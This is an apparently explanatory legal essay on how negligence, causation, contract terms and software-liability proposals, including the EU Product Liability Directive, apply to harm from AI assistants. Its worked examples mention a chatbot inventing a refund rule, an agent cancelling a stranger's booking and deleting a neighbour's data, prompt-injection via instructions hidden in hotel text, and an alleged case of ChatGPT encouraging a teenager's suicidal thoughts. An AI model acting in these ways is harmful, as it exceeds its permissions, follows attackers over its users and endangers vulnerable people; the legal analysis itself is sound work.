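Causation, like the other elements of negligence, only has to be more likely than not, according to Stewarts' *Causation* (2021), a law firm's guide to English law, and Herbosch on American law. Suppose the travel company left out software that catches 80 percent of false answers. Without better evidence, there is an 80 percent chance that the software would have caught the false refund rule, so the customer with the $800 ticket recovers her whole $400. If the best affordable software caught only 40 percent, she would recover nothing.

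This all-or-nothing rule gives odd results over many customers. In the earlier example, 100 customers a year each lost $400. A company that left out the 80 percent check would owe the 100 customers a total of $40,000, although the check would have helped only 80 of them. A company that left out a 40 percent check would owe nothing, although the check would have saved 40 customers a total of $16,000.

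Some American courts relax the rule by compensating a claimant for a lost chance, which would give the customer $160 in the 40 percent case. But Herbosch notes that they do this mainly in medical malpractice cases. The House of Lords refused to compensate for a lost chance in *Hotson v East Berkshire* (1987), where prompt treatment would have given an injured boy only a 25 percent chance of avoiding a permanent disability.

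When a precaution has several steps, the probabilities that each step works are multiplied together. If the software flags 80 percent of false answers and an employee recognises 60 percent of the flagged errors, together they stop 48 percent, just under half, and the customer loses. If the employee recognises 70 percent, they stop 56 percent and the customer wins.

Reading a sample of old conversations might have revealed the same error before she asked her question. Suppose staff should have read one conversation in twenty, and would have recognised and fixed any error they saw. If the assistant had given the false answer to 30 other customers, the sample would have had a 79 percent chance of including at least one of those conversations. With 13 earlier customers the chance is 49 percent, and with 14 it is 51 percent. She would therefore have to prove how long the assistant had been making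 the mistake.

She must also show what she would have done with the right answer. If she would have claimed the discount before her trip, she lost $400 because of the error. If she had no proof of the bereavement and so could never have claimed the discount, she lost nothing.

Detection rates matter only when there is no better evidence, like a direct test of the checking software. The software is separate from the model, so an expert can run it on the exact answer the customer received and see whether it raises an alarm. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) reports that the Taskforce expects experts to fill gaps in the evidence with experiments of this kind, such as testing prompts in different scenarios.

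The difficulty of explaining why a model produced a particular output is less of an obstacle here than many writers fear. The customer needs to know whether a check would have caught the false rule, not why the model wrote it. The stranger whose seat the assistant cancelled does not need percentages, because an ownership check would certainly have stopped the command.

### Logs, and what happens without them

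An expert can repeat the test only if the company kept the answer. A claimant's lawyer should ask for:

- the whole conversation, including any commands the model sent to other software
- the model's version, and the instructions the company gave it
- the refund page as it stood on that day
- the guardrail's score for the answer, and the score at which it would have blocked one
- earlier complaints and test results about the same kind of question

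Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) advises lawyers to consider early whether such evidence exists and how to preserve it. It also mentions model cards, in which developers describe a model's abilities and limits.

A company's failure to keep records may help the claimant's case. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a shipping company had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the English Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently and the company's critically. According to *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026), the Taskforce would extend this approach to a vendor that should have recorded certain inputs but did not. The claimant still has to offer some evidence, such as a screenshot, and the approach applies only where keeping the record was part of the company's duty.

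California has gone further. In 1961 a father and his five-year-old son drowned, unseen by anyone, in a Palm Springs motel pool that had no lifeguard, although a statute required the owners to provide one or post a warning sign. Justice Tobriner's opinion in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) required the owners to prove that the missing lifeguard had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would have been a witness as well as a rescuer. Similarly, a guardrail that logs its decisions stops some bad answers and leaves evidence about the ones it misses.

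But the motel owners had broken a safety statute, and few American deployers have a statutory duty to log conversations, so a claimant would have to argue that keeping records is part of ordinary care. Herbosch thinks it arguably already is, to some extent, since a company that never monitored its system will struggle to show that it was diligent.

Losing a log is different from never having kept one. Plaintiff Magazine's *My dog ate your evidence* discusses *Galanek v. Wismar* (1999), in which a lawyer let a client's defective car be destroyed and the California court would not let him benefit from the missing evidence. In federal court, a company that routinely deletes chat logs after 30 days usually faces no penalty unless it should already have expected a lawsuit. A customer who suspects an error should therefore complain quickly in writing and ask the company to keep the conversation.

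### Several careless companies

The but-for test can fail when more than one company was careless. Suppose the vendor of the travel assistant should have built in software to flag doubtful answers, and the travel company should have employed someone to read the flags, but neither did. The vendor can correctly argue that nobody would have read its flags, and the travel company can correctly argue that its employee would have had no flags to read. A strict but-for test would therefore excuse them both.

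English law relaxes the but-for test in some cases through a principle called material contribution to damage. According to Mishcon de Reya, the principle applies where several parties' breaches of duty each contributed to a single harm, but none was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then only has to prove that a party's carelessness made a material contribution, which *Understanding causation in Clinical Negligence* (St John's Chambers, 2018) describes as one that is "more than negligible".

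Judges have used the principle of material contribution mostly in cases of industrial disease and medical negligence. In *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016), a hospital negligently delayed a scan for a man with appendicitis, and an infection spread and damaged his heart. The trial judge found that he had not proved that the delay caused the complications, and awarded him $2,000 for extra suffering. He eventually received $60,000 because the delay had contributed materially to the damage.

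The Taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why the approach could not apply to AI, and notes that the UK Supreme Court recently endorsed it as a general principle. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one run by an AI system. Both negligently discharge equal amounts into a river, and together they push pollution over a threshold. If neither discharge would have crossed the threshold alone, both plants already meet the ordinary but-for test. The principle matters more if a third plant discharges the same amount and any two discharges would have been enough to cross the threshold.

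The vendor and the travel company are in a slightly different position, because either omission alone was enough to let the false answer through. An English judge would have to extend the principle a little to hold both liable. An American court could hold both liable under section 27 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, which treats each of two sufficient causes as a cause.

The Taskforce also mentions *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), in which workers developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show which exposure was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk as sufficient. English judges have kept this exception narrow. People suing over unchecked output should rarely need it, because an expert can usually test whether a check would have caught the error.

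### When someone else's act comes in between

When another person's act contributes to the harm after the deployer's carelessness, English lawyers ask whether that act was independent enough to break the chain of causation. The model's own behaviour usually will not break it. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce compares an autonomous AI system to a child, whose deliberate act does not normally excuse the adult who should have been supervising.

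A user's carelessness usually reduces the damages without ending the claim. It breaks the chain of causation only if the user behaved very unreasonably, as in *McKew v Holland* (1969), where a man with a weakened leg went down a steep staircase without a handrail and lost his claim for the second injury. The customer with the $800 ticket was not that unreasonable when she overlooked a line saying the assistant could make mistakes. But she would lose if she had read the true rule on the refund page and bought the ticket anyway, hoping to hold the company to the chatbot's answer, because she would not have relied on that answer.

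The stranger's claim should also succeed if a user made a mistake. Suppose the assistant had asked the other customer to confirm the cancellation, and he clicked "yes" without noticing the wrong booking reference. Companies should expect this kind of mistake, so it does not break the chain of causation. The customer may have to share the blame, but the stranger's damages should not be reduced, because he did nothing wrong.

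A criminal's deliberate act usually breaks the chain of causation, unless the defendant's job was to guard against it. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator left a client's house unlocked while he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took her jewellery. The decorator was liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. The Taskforce takes a similar view of AI. According to Pinsent Masons, it thinks developers and deployers are unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse unless the AI was "obviously dangerous", or they had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. American law reaches a similar result through what Herbosch calls "enabling torts", in which one person's negligence makes another's wrongdoing possible.

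The travel company could have stopped the script in the hotel summary from running by encoding the text, a precaution meant to prevent this kind of attack, so the attacker's crime does not excuse the company. If a scammer instead asked the assistant to write a convincing email and used it to defraud someone elsewhere, the company would probably not be liable.

If the developer changes the model without notice, the deployer is in much the same position as any firm whose supplier makes a mistake, and still has no excuse for skipping a precaution it should have taken anyway. Developers regularly update the models they host, so a deployer should expect changes, especially if it has not tied its product to a fixed version. Software that compares answers with the refund page would also work on the new model's answers, so the company's failure to install it remains a cause of the loss.

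The company has a better argument if it tested the old model thoroughly and reasonably relied on those tests. It could then say it was not careless, because a change it knew nothing about made its tests worthless. The supplier may also share the blame. A&O Shearman notes, with some surprise, the Taskforce's view that software updates could support a finding that a vendor had assumed a duty of care.

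A deployer that notices the change and carries on may bear the whole loss. In *Taylor v Rover* (1966), an employer kept a badly hardened chisel in use after a splinter had flown off it, and another splinter injured a workman's eye. The court held the employer liable, not the manufacturer. A travel company that saw complaints rise after a model update and did nothing would be in the same position.

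### Disclaimers and the user's share of the blame

Many chat windows display a warning to check important information, and a deployer can argue that a user who ignored it was partly to blame. In England a judge may reduce the user's damages by whatever amount seems fair, but the Taskforce stresses that contributory negligence "is never a complete defence". If a judge found the customer with the $800 ticket 25 percent at fault, she would receive $300 instead of $400. Most American states also reduce damages for shared fault, but many of them bar a claimant who was half or more to blame. A few other states bar anyone who was at fault at all.

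The Taskforce expects the division of fault to depend on who the user was and how much they checked. It thinks a business user is more likely to share the blame than a private one. Mishcon de Reya cites the Taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. That case is easy because the driver knew about the danger, but most people who rely on a false answer do not know it is false.

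Claimants can object that a warning to check is useless to someone who has no means of checking. The force of this objection varies with the question:

- The customer with the $800 ticket could have opened the refund page, if she knew that it existed. Her share of the blame might be larger if the answer had linked to it, as Air Canada's chatbot did.
- The pharmacy's customer could not work out a safe dose of a blood thinner herself, and probably asked the assistant for that reason. Telling her to ask a pharmacist would be fairer, provided that one was available.

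When a fact is easy to check, the company can usually check it with less effort than its customers can. One program can compare a million answers with the company's refund page, while each customer would have to find and read the page herself. But some facts are known only to the customer, such as her travel date, and if she tells the assistant the wrong date, it is reasonable for her to bear the loss.

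Repeating a warning may not help much if the rest of the conversation undermines it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who took his own life allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and dissuaded him from confiding in them. According to Mandagere, OpenAI answered that ChatGPT advised him more than a hundred times to consult crisis resources. A jury could treat those warnings as evidence of care, but it could also ask why ChatGPT continued the conversation after detecting the danger so often.

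### How contracts move the loss

A contract between developer and deployer can determine who finally pays. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) explains that a developer of a general-purpose model may try to exclude liability for a customer's particular use and make the deployer responsible for testing. Other common terms are warranties about accuracy, caps on damages and indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses.

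These terms do not bind the injured person, who never agreed to them. Suppose the pharmacy has to pay a customer $50,000, and a judge finds the developer 30 percent responsible. An English pharmacy could claim $15,000 from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. But the Act lets the parties exclude or limit such claims by contract. If the developer's terms cap its liability at the $6,000 that the pharmacy paid in fees last year, the pharmacy bears $44,000. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a business's standard terms.

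If a contract term requires the pharmacy, as deployer, to test outputs, the victim can also use that term as evidence that the pharmacy knew nobody else was checking the answers.

Large companies can negotiate the developer's contract terms, but a small travel agency usually has to accept them. Its lawyer should therefore read the liability cap before deciding how much checking the agency can safely skip.

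### How mock jurors divided the blame

In an American trial, a jury often decides each party's percentage of fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, tested how people do this when an AI system was involved. They registered their plan in advance and recruited 199 US participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each participant read two of four short stories in which someone lost $100,000:

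- A fan made fake recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped.
- A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced long excerpts for other users.
- An AI agent, asked to speed up a restaurant's website, deleted data belonging to a neighbouring business on the same server.

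The researchers first taught participants to look for lack of care, but-for cause and foreseeability. In the first of three phases, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Before phase two, the researchers told them that the system was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In phase three, participants learned how the law converts fault into money and saw a live calculation of who would pay what.

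In phase one, 36 percent of participants gave the AI system some of the blame in at least one story. They did so more often in the stories about the manuscript and the deleted data, where the deployer's product had contributed to the harm, than in the other two.

The researchers then asked where this blame went in phase two, and the answer depends on how it is measured. Three participants had divided the fault over the manuscript identically, assigning 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI system. One moved all 15 points to the deployer. Another spread them in proportion to the existing shares, leaving the victim with 12 percent, the deployer with 47 and the user with 41. The third gave the victim 25, the deployer 30 and the user 45, which lowered the deployer's share.

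If the deployer should absorb all of the system's blame, the second and third participants both moved some of it to the wrong people, as happened in 73 percent of the 97 cases in which a participant had blamed the system. If a proportional split is acceptable, only the third participant did so, and the figure is 27 percent. Negligence law does not generally require the deployer to answer for everything the system did, so 27 percent is the safer figure to cite in court.

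Phase three tested rules under which a small change in fault has a large effect on damages. Under one such rule, a victim who is at least half to blame gets nothing. Participants rarely changed their findings to get around these rules. Among those who learned of a rule, 10 of 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. No single rule had a statistically significant effect, but all four together produced a small shift of about 4 percentage points in the victim's favour.

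Participants who did move a share of fault across a threshold seldom mentioned compensation. One cut the victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to preserve his compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Another raised the deployer's share from 10 to 51 percent by assuming that it had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though the story did not say so.

The experiment has clear limits. Participants, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone and read one paragraph per story, whereas jurors hear witnesses and argue with each other. In some groups, few participants started near the rule's threshold, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Every group could blame the AI system at some point, an option that real jurors do not have on their verdict form. The same company developed and deployed the system in every story, so the results do not show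 how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a deployer.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that legislators make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable for a harm they caused together, so that the victim could collect the full award from either. Some American states already do this for pollution. The researchers argue that the rule would protect victims when jurors shift blame onto a user who cannot pay, and that jurors seem unlikely to invent fault to trigger it. They accept that it could burden small companies.

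The proposal would help the stranger with the cancelled seat. If a jury put 60 percent of the fault on the travel company and 40 percent on the man who clicked "yes", the stranger could collect all $900 from the company. Under a rule that each defendant owes only its own share, he would get $540 from the company and have to pursue the man for the other $360.

It would not help the customer with the $800 ticket, who has only one defendant. If jurors moved 15 points of the chatbot's blame onto her, she would receive $60 less. In 24 percent of the cases in which participants had blamed the AI system, the blame moved only to the victim, as it would here. A judge could reduce this risk by telling jurors that a claimant bears fault only for her own carelessness, and that the chatbot's mistakes are no reason to raise her share. Nguyen and colleagues did not test such an instruction.

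## Proposals to make software makers liable

When the travel company's assistant invents a refund rule or cancels the wrong seat, the person harmed will usually sue the travel company. The firm that wrote the software seldom has to pay, and for decades lawyers and security experts have proposed laws to change that. Their proposals deal with insecure software in general. But Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, observes that "software" includes programs built on statistical AI models, so a new liability law would apply to AI developers too. It might not apply to deployers, and it might not treat a failure to check outputs as a fault.

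### Why insecure software rarely leads to damages

American courts have let people sue when faulty code caused bodily injury, for example when a heart monitor burned a patient's heart. But most software can cause only financial loss, and the economic loss rule usually bars claims for such loss.

Contract law rarely fills the gap. Jim Dempsey, who teaches law at Berkeley, explains in the podcast interview *Jim Dempsey on Standards for Software Liability* (Pell and Dempsey, 2024) that a merchant who sells goods implicitly promises that nothing is significantly wrong with them. The merchant can usually withdraw that promise with words such as "as is". The promise also applies only to sales of goods, and software companies mostly license their products or run them as online services. Musser adds that courts routinely enforce software disclaimers, even in standard contracts that the customer could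 not negotiate.

A claimant who gets past these obstacles still has to show how secure the software should have been. The Record quotes Dempsey on the disagreement over "how to define a reasonably secure software product". As Just Security points out, there is also little scientific evidence about which security measures work, so an expert may struggle to tell a jury that a missing measure would have stopped an attack.

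Losses are hard to prove because they depend on the attacker's skill and the customer's security as well as on the software. They also vary widely. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate*, a survey by researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, cites studies that put the median cost of a cyber incident between $50,000 and $250,000, and the mean between $400,000 and $7 million.

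### The 2023 strategy and its fate

In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to plan US cyber defence, proposed making "final goods assemblers" of software, hardware and firmware liable for damage from known vulnerabilities that they had left unpatched. The term fits a company that builds a product on someone else's model, but a model's tendency to invent refund rules is not a vulnerability that a patch can fix.

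In its National Cybersecurity Strategy of March 2023, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law "establishing liability for software products and services", in a passage quoted in Techdirt's critical article *Move Over, Software Developers*. The law would stop companies with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract and require more care in high-risk uses. A safe harbour would protect companies that developed and maintained their software securely.

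This amounts to a statutory duty of care. A company would have to take reasonable precautions, and one that followed the listed practices would not have to argue about what was reasonable. The strategy had no list of forbidden flaws, so the weak status of CWE-1426 would matter little compared with the content of the safe harbour. The drafters would probably have started with NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, whose 2024 supplement on generative AI recommends validating a model's inputs and outputs. A company that let every output through unchecked might then have lost the safe harbour's protection.

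The words "products and services" could cover a chatbot that a travel company runs on its own website, so this design might have applied to some deployers. But the strategy was about security, so it would have helped the customer whose login an attacker stole but not the one with the $800 ticket.

Congress has not passed such a law. In February 2025, Dempsey (2025) acknowledged in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally assume the idea was dead. He urged the Trump administration to start with government purchasing instead, by making suppliers liable for common flaws they could have eliminated. The administration has since reversed an earlier effort to impose stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026).

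The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026), released on 6 March 2026, warns against reducing cyber defence to "a costly checklist" and promises to "address liability" without saying whose. The promise appears between reducing compliance burdens and aligning regulators, so it more likely means protecting companies from lawsuits than exposing them to more. The National Cyber Director had promised an action plan that might have clarified this, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (2026) notes that none appeared with the strategy.

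The White House also left CISA's secure-by-design pledge out of the strategy. About 300 firms had signed it by April 2025, when the two officials leading the work resigned, according to Nextgov's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025). Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the campaign's future was in doubt. The current administration shows no sign of turning the pledge into a legal duty.

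### Dempsey's floor of known flaws

Dempsey published a more exact plan in January 2024. He argues that existing frameworks concentrate on how a company develops software, when the law should begin with the product. Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, proposes federal legislation that people could enforce in private lawsuits. It would treat flaws in three ways:

- **The floor** is a list of well-known flaws that developers know how to avoid, such as default passwords. A vendor would be liable almost automatically for the harm they cause.
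- **The middle ground** covers flaws that are not on the list. The claimant would have to show that the vendor could have used a safer design without much extra cost.
- **The safe harbour** protects a vendor from liability for hard-to-detect flaws above the floor if it followed demanding development practices, such as feeding random data into the program to see whether it breaks.

CISA would choose the floor, a list of weaknesses, from MITRE's catalogue after a public consultation. Dempsey guessed that the list might contain two dozen to a hundred of the 934 weaknesses in the catalogue at the time.

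CWE-1426 was not among the 934, because MITRE added it six months later. It would be a poor candidate even now, because Dempsey wants CISA to select weaknesses that are "really concrete" and MITRE has not finished this entry. The standard in the entry is also each company's own policy, and Dempsey makes a similar criticism of NIST's framework, where developers define their own risks and requirements.

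Older entries on the floor would still cover some unchecked output. Cross-site scripting, the flaw that exposed the customer's login, is one of Dempsey's examples of a weakness that developers can eliminate entirely. His 2025 proposal would also have government suppliers attest that their products never place "user-provided input" in database queries. If an assistant wrote a dangerous query, its vendor might argue that the model, not the user, had provided the text. Lawmakers could prevent that argument by writing "untrusted text" instead and giving model output as an example.

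The new rules would probably not make the travel company liable. Dempsey is mainly thinking of lawsuits in which businesses recover losses from the makers of software they use. He would leave the liability of software users to ordinary negligence and sector-specific rules, according to Assured (2024), and expects courts to divide responsibility case by case. So if the travel company had bought its assistant, it could claim against the vendor over the script attack, but the customer would still have to sue the travel company in negligence. If its own engineers had built the assistant on a licensed model, a court would first have to decide whether a company that writes software only for its own website is a software maker.

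Dempsey would impose liability only when someone exploits a flaw and causes damage, because he wants to discourage people from searching for harmless flaws and suing over them. The stranger who lost his seat would get nothing under this plan, because the model made a mistake and nobody attacked the reservation system. If an attacker had caused the same cancellation by hiding an instruction in a hotel review, the stranger might have a claim.

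Nearly all recent proposals would make software makers liable only for failures involving hackers. Musser criticises this limit by comparing two disasters that each cost about $10 billion. In 2017 hackers backed by the Russian state slipped the NotPetya malware into accounting software made by a small Ukrainian firm, which could hardly have stopped them. In 2024 CrowdStrike released a faulty update without enough testing. The proposals would expose the Ukrainian firm to liability but not CrowdStrike, because no hacker was involved in CrowdStrike's failure.

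The limit is awkward for AI, which often fails without an attacker. Even when there is an attacker, experts may disagree about whether the attack exploited a vulnerability. Musser gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because pieces of tape make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign. Exploiting a vulnerability usually means getting past a formal security barrier, which the tape does not do. The same disagreement could arise over instructions hidden in a hotel review.

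### Lawsuits over the safe harbour and lists that age

*Incentives for Improving Software Security* (Lipner, 2024) is the most detailed case against Dempsey's plan. Lipner runs an industry group for software security and created Microsoft's secure development process, so he knows the work and has an interest in the outcome. He expects claimants to argue that any harmful flaw proves the vendor did not qualify for the safe harbour. Even if judges dismissed most of these suits, vendors would spend money on lawyers and defensive paperwork that they could have spent on security.

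Charlotte Tschider, a law professor, suggests having someone certify a company's compliance before any lawsuit. Lipner answers that few people can judge a development process well, and most who can would rather build one. He recalls that the US government abandoned a 2004 attempt at a similar evaluation scheme because the task was difficult and the governments involved doubted they could find enough talented evaluators.

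This objection is weaker against the floor, because an expert can test whether a web page encodes its text without examining how the company works. Lipner doubts, however, that vendors can reliably avoid many of the flaws Dempsey would put there, since attack text takes many obscure forms. Dempsey replies that 15 weaknesses appeared on every annual list of the most dangerous from 2019 to 2023, and he blames developers who refuse to adopt better methods. But the weaknesses could equally have persisted because they are hard to remove. Lipner may well be right about a large product with millions of lines of code. The travel company's assistant, however, displays the model's text in one chat window, so its vendor would have little excuse for such a flaw.

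Lipner also warns that detailed rules go out of date. Dempsey praises a 168-page Microsoft guide from 2011, but Lipner points out that its 32 required fixes for memory errors depend on a 2008 programming tool that Microsoft has since replaced. Dempsey answers that the basic flaws hardly change and that the government can revise the list. That answer works for encoding, but not for checking a model's content, where OWASP changed its advice and rankings within two years. A statute that named a particular kind of guardrail might soon protect companies that use a poor one.

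Lipner would prefer vendors to publish their development processes in detail and attest to the government that they follow them, with audits and penalties for false statements. Customers could then compare vendors, and a claimant could show that a company had ignored its own published process. But he wanted to build this system on federal purchasing rules that the Trump administration has since cut back.

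In Lawfare, law professors Derek Bambauer and Melanie Teplinsky propose a safe harbour for companies that follow best practices and an "inverse safe harbor" that would make developers automatically liable for defined worst practices. Those could include connecting a model to a reservation system without checking who owns each reservation. A court could apply that rule without deciding how accurate a model should be.

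### Software as a defective product

In a 2023 article, Chinmayi Sharma and Benjamin Zipursky argue that Congress should base software liability on product liability instead of negligence. The Strauss Center's *Sharma Discusses Cybersecurity Liability Issues* (2023) summarises their reasons, which include better incentives for security and a smaller gap in knowledge between the industry and the courts. Under this model, a claimant would compare the product with a reasonable alternative design and would not have to find out which employee rejected the safer option or why. Musser reports that Sharma and Zipursky also want Congress to declare software a product, relax the economic loss rule and make liability waivers unenforceable.

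The model has no floor, so CWE-1426 would be at most evidence of a known danger. The customer with the $800 ticket could describe an alternative assistant that displays the published refund page whenever someone asks about refunds. The court would then weigh that design's cost against its benefit, much as it would under the Hand formula. She would have an easier time with evidence than in a negligence claim, but the standard would not be much lower.

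A plaintiff should challenge the assistant's overall design, not the individual answer. Product liability also covers manufacturing defects, in which one item departs from the maker's design. The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI* argues that this definition does not suit AI software. An airbag's maker decides exactly when it should open, but no engineer decides each sentence a language model will write.

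Dempsey uses the same test for his middle ground but would not rely on it alone. A jury's verdict form records only whether the product was unreasonably dangerous and how much the defendant must pay, so other developers learn little from it. He thinks it would take decades of cases to establish clear rules.

Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers product liability one of the most promising approaches to AI harm. Product liability could also apply to some deployers, because it traditionally covers sellers as well as manufacturers. The travel company lets customers use its assistant while selling them tickets, but does not sell the assistant itself. Two New Jersey cases suggest which deployers courts might hold liable. In *Magrine v. Krasnica* (1967), a dentist was not strictly liable for a defective needle that broke in a patient's jaw. In *Newmark v.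 Gimbel's* (1969), the state's highest court held that a beauty parlour could be strictly liable for a hair-waving lotion that injured a customer. The travel company is closer to the beauty parlour, since it uses someone else's product in an ordinary commercial service, while a hospital with a triage assistant is closer to the dentist.

### Programmers as professionals

Choi would hold programmers to professional malpractice standards, like doctors and lawyers. According to Musser, Choi thinks software is too complex for formal measurements to settle whether it is good enough. Courts would instead ask other professionals whether the developer had worked competently. In *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, Choi writes that those who hope compliance with NIST's documents could satisfy the duty of care are hoping for a "quick-fix solution".

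Musser supports the malpractice model but would limit who can claim. Because a single error can harm millions of people, only those with a contract or a nearly contractual relationship with the developer could recover their losses. They could claim for ordinary bugs as well as vulnerabilities. Malpractice is already an exception to the economic loss rule, so judges would not have to create a new one.

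Under the professional model, liability for unchecked output would depend on which check was missing. Most web developers would testify that a competent colleague encodes text from an untrusted source. They would probably disagree about whether a competent colleague also compares every answer with a refund page, and a court that follows professional custom would be reluctant to choose between their views. CWE-1426 is too unsettled to resolve the disagreement.

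The travel company is not a software professional, so it would normally be the claimant. If it compensated customers for harm caused by the vendor's careless work, it could recover the money from the vendor. The customers, who have no contract with the vendor, would probably have no malpractice claim, and neither would the stranger. Both would keep any ordinary negligence claims they now have against the travel company.

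Disclaimers could defeat even the travel company's claim. American lawyers generally may not have clients waive malpractice claims in advance unless the clients have independent legal advice. Software companies are not bound by such a rule, so a malpractice law would achieve little unless it also limited the disclaimers in their contracts.

### Where opinion divides

The DFRLab survey covers 123 articles on software liability published between 1967 and 2023, and records which ideas each one mentioned, endorsed or criticised. It warns that its selection may not be representative and that the coding was partly subjective. Still, the counts show which issues writers have argued about and which they have neglected.

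Product liability came up in 97 articles and negligence in 95, and writers have debated the two from the beginning without settling the question. Product liability had more supporters than negligence, but also more critics. Only seven of the 86 articles that mentioned both endorsed both. The choice seems to depend partly on the writer's purpose. Writers who wanted to compensate victims were much more likely than others to favour strict product liability, which depends less on how the vendor behaved.

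Articles agreed more on using standards for secure development, which 34 of the 47 that mentioned them endorsed. But few discussed the details, and only one dealt with code audits or penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The articles therefore give courts and legislatures little help in deciding how much testing is enough, which is also the main uncertainty about checking a model's output.

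Writers disagreed about whether to set different rules for different sectors, and just under half of the 31 articles that discussed the idea endorsed it. The R Street Institute's *Stakeholders identify challenges facing Cairncross as top White House cyber official* quotes a related worry that the Biden framework could have become a "rigid, one-size-fits-all model". Varying the rules by risk would suit AI well, since a pharmacy's AI assistant is more likely to injure people than a travel company's.

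A company with five employees cannot afford the paperwork that Microsoft can, so a law might exempt firms below a certain revenue or give them simpler standards. The DFRLab researchers note that lawmakers might still want to cover a small vendor that sells software to a water treatment plant. An exemption based only on size would also be a mistake for AI, because a small pharmacy's AI assistant can give a lethal answer. Requiring a short list of cheap precautions, such as encoding text and checking who owns a booking, would burden small firms much less than requiring them to document everything.

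Open-source authors, who publish code for anyone to use for free, are the easiest group to exempt. None of the nine articles in the survey that mentioned them supported making them liable. Many are volunteers who might stop sharing their work if they risked a lawsuit. The DFRLab researchers suggest requiring companies that build open-source code into their products to use it responsibly. Applied to AI, that principle would protect a hobbyist who publishes a small model for free, and leave the travel company responsible for checking the answers its customers get from the model.

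## Statutes that change who pays for AI harm

The European Union has passed a law that makes software companies pay for some injuries without proof of carelessness. It applies to products released from 9 December 2026. American proposals for software liability have stalled, but California, Texas and Colorado have passed AI statutes that are narrower than the EU law. Members of Congress disagree about whether to add to these statutes or override them.

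### Strict liability for software in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law written for physical goods. Both laws impose strict liability, but the new one adds software to the definition of a product. The new directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected this date from 9 December, which had left out products released on that day.

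The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts an AI system as a product whether people install it or use it over the internet, according to the explanatory recitals in the text prepared for signature.

An assistant launched in 2025 is initially covered by the 1985 law. If an update or the system's own continuous learning later changes it substantially, it counts as a new product and the new rules apply.

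### When a deployer counts as the manufacturer

Manufacturers include companies that develop a product, even for their own use, and companies that put their own name on a product someone else made. The travel company would be a manufacturer if its engineers built the assistant on a licensed model, or if it put its own brand on a vendor's tool. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about firms that sell AI agents under their own brand. A deployer that shows a vendor's assistant under the vendor's name is usually not a manufacturer.

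The Directive covers free supply in the course of business, so the assistant can be covered even though customers use it for free. But the Directive does not apply to "services as such", so the travel company could argue that the assistant is only part of the service of selling tickets. That argument is weaker than it would be in the American cases about the dentist's needle and the hair lotion, because the Directive expressly covers companies that develop a product for their own use.

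A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product outside the maker's control. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

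A company that gives a vendor's assistant its own refund page to work from meets neither condition. A pharmacy probably meets both if it takes a vendor's tool meant for questions about opening hours and instructs it to recommend doses. A company that switches off a vendor's output filter might meet both, unless the vendor offered that setting and had assessed its risks.

The model inside the assistant is a component, so a customer who took the wrong dose could sue the developer as well as the pharmacy and collect the full amount from either. Neither company can limit its liability to her by contract. The developer has a defence if it can show that the defect came from the design of the pharmacy's product. It would argue that the pharmacy let a general-purpose model recommend doses without any checks, so the lack of output checking still matters when the two companies argue over who pays.

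### Which losses the Directive covers

The Directive compensates people, not companies, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except property used only for work and the defective product itself
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work

Under the Directive, if an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can claim the cost of recovering them, unless a backup can restore them for free. The neighbouring business whose files an agent deleted in the mock jury experiment could claim nothing.

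The recitals exclude pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination, but victims keep any rights they have under other laws. The customer whose login an attacker stole would therefore have to rely on data protection law for the privacy breach.

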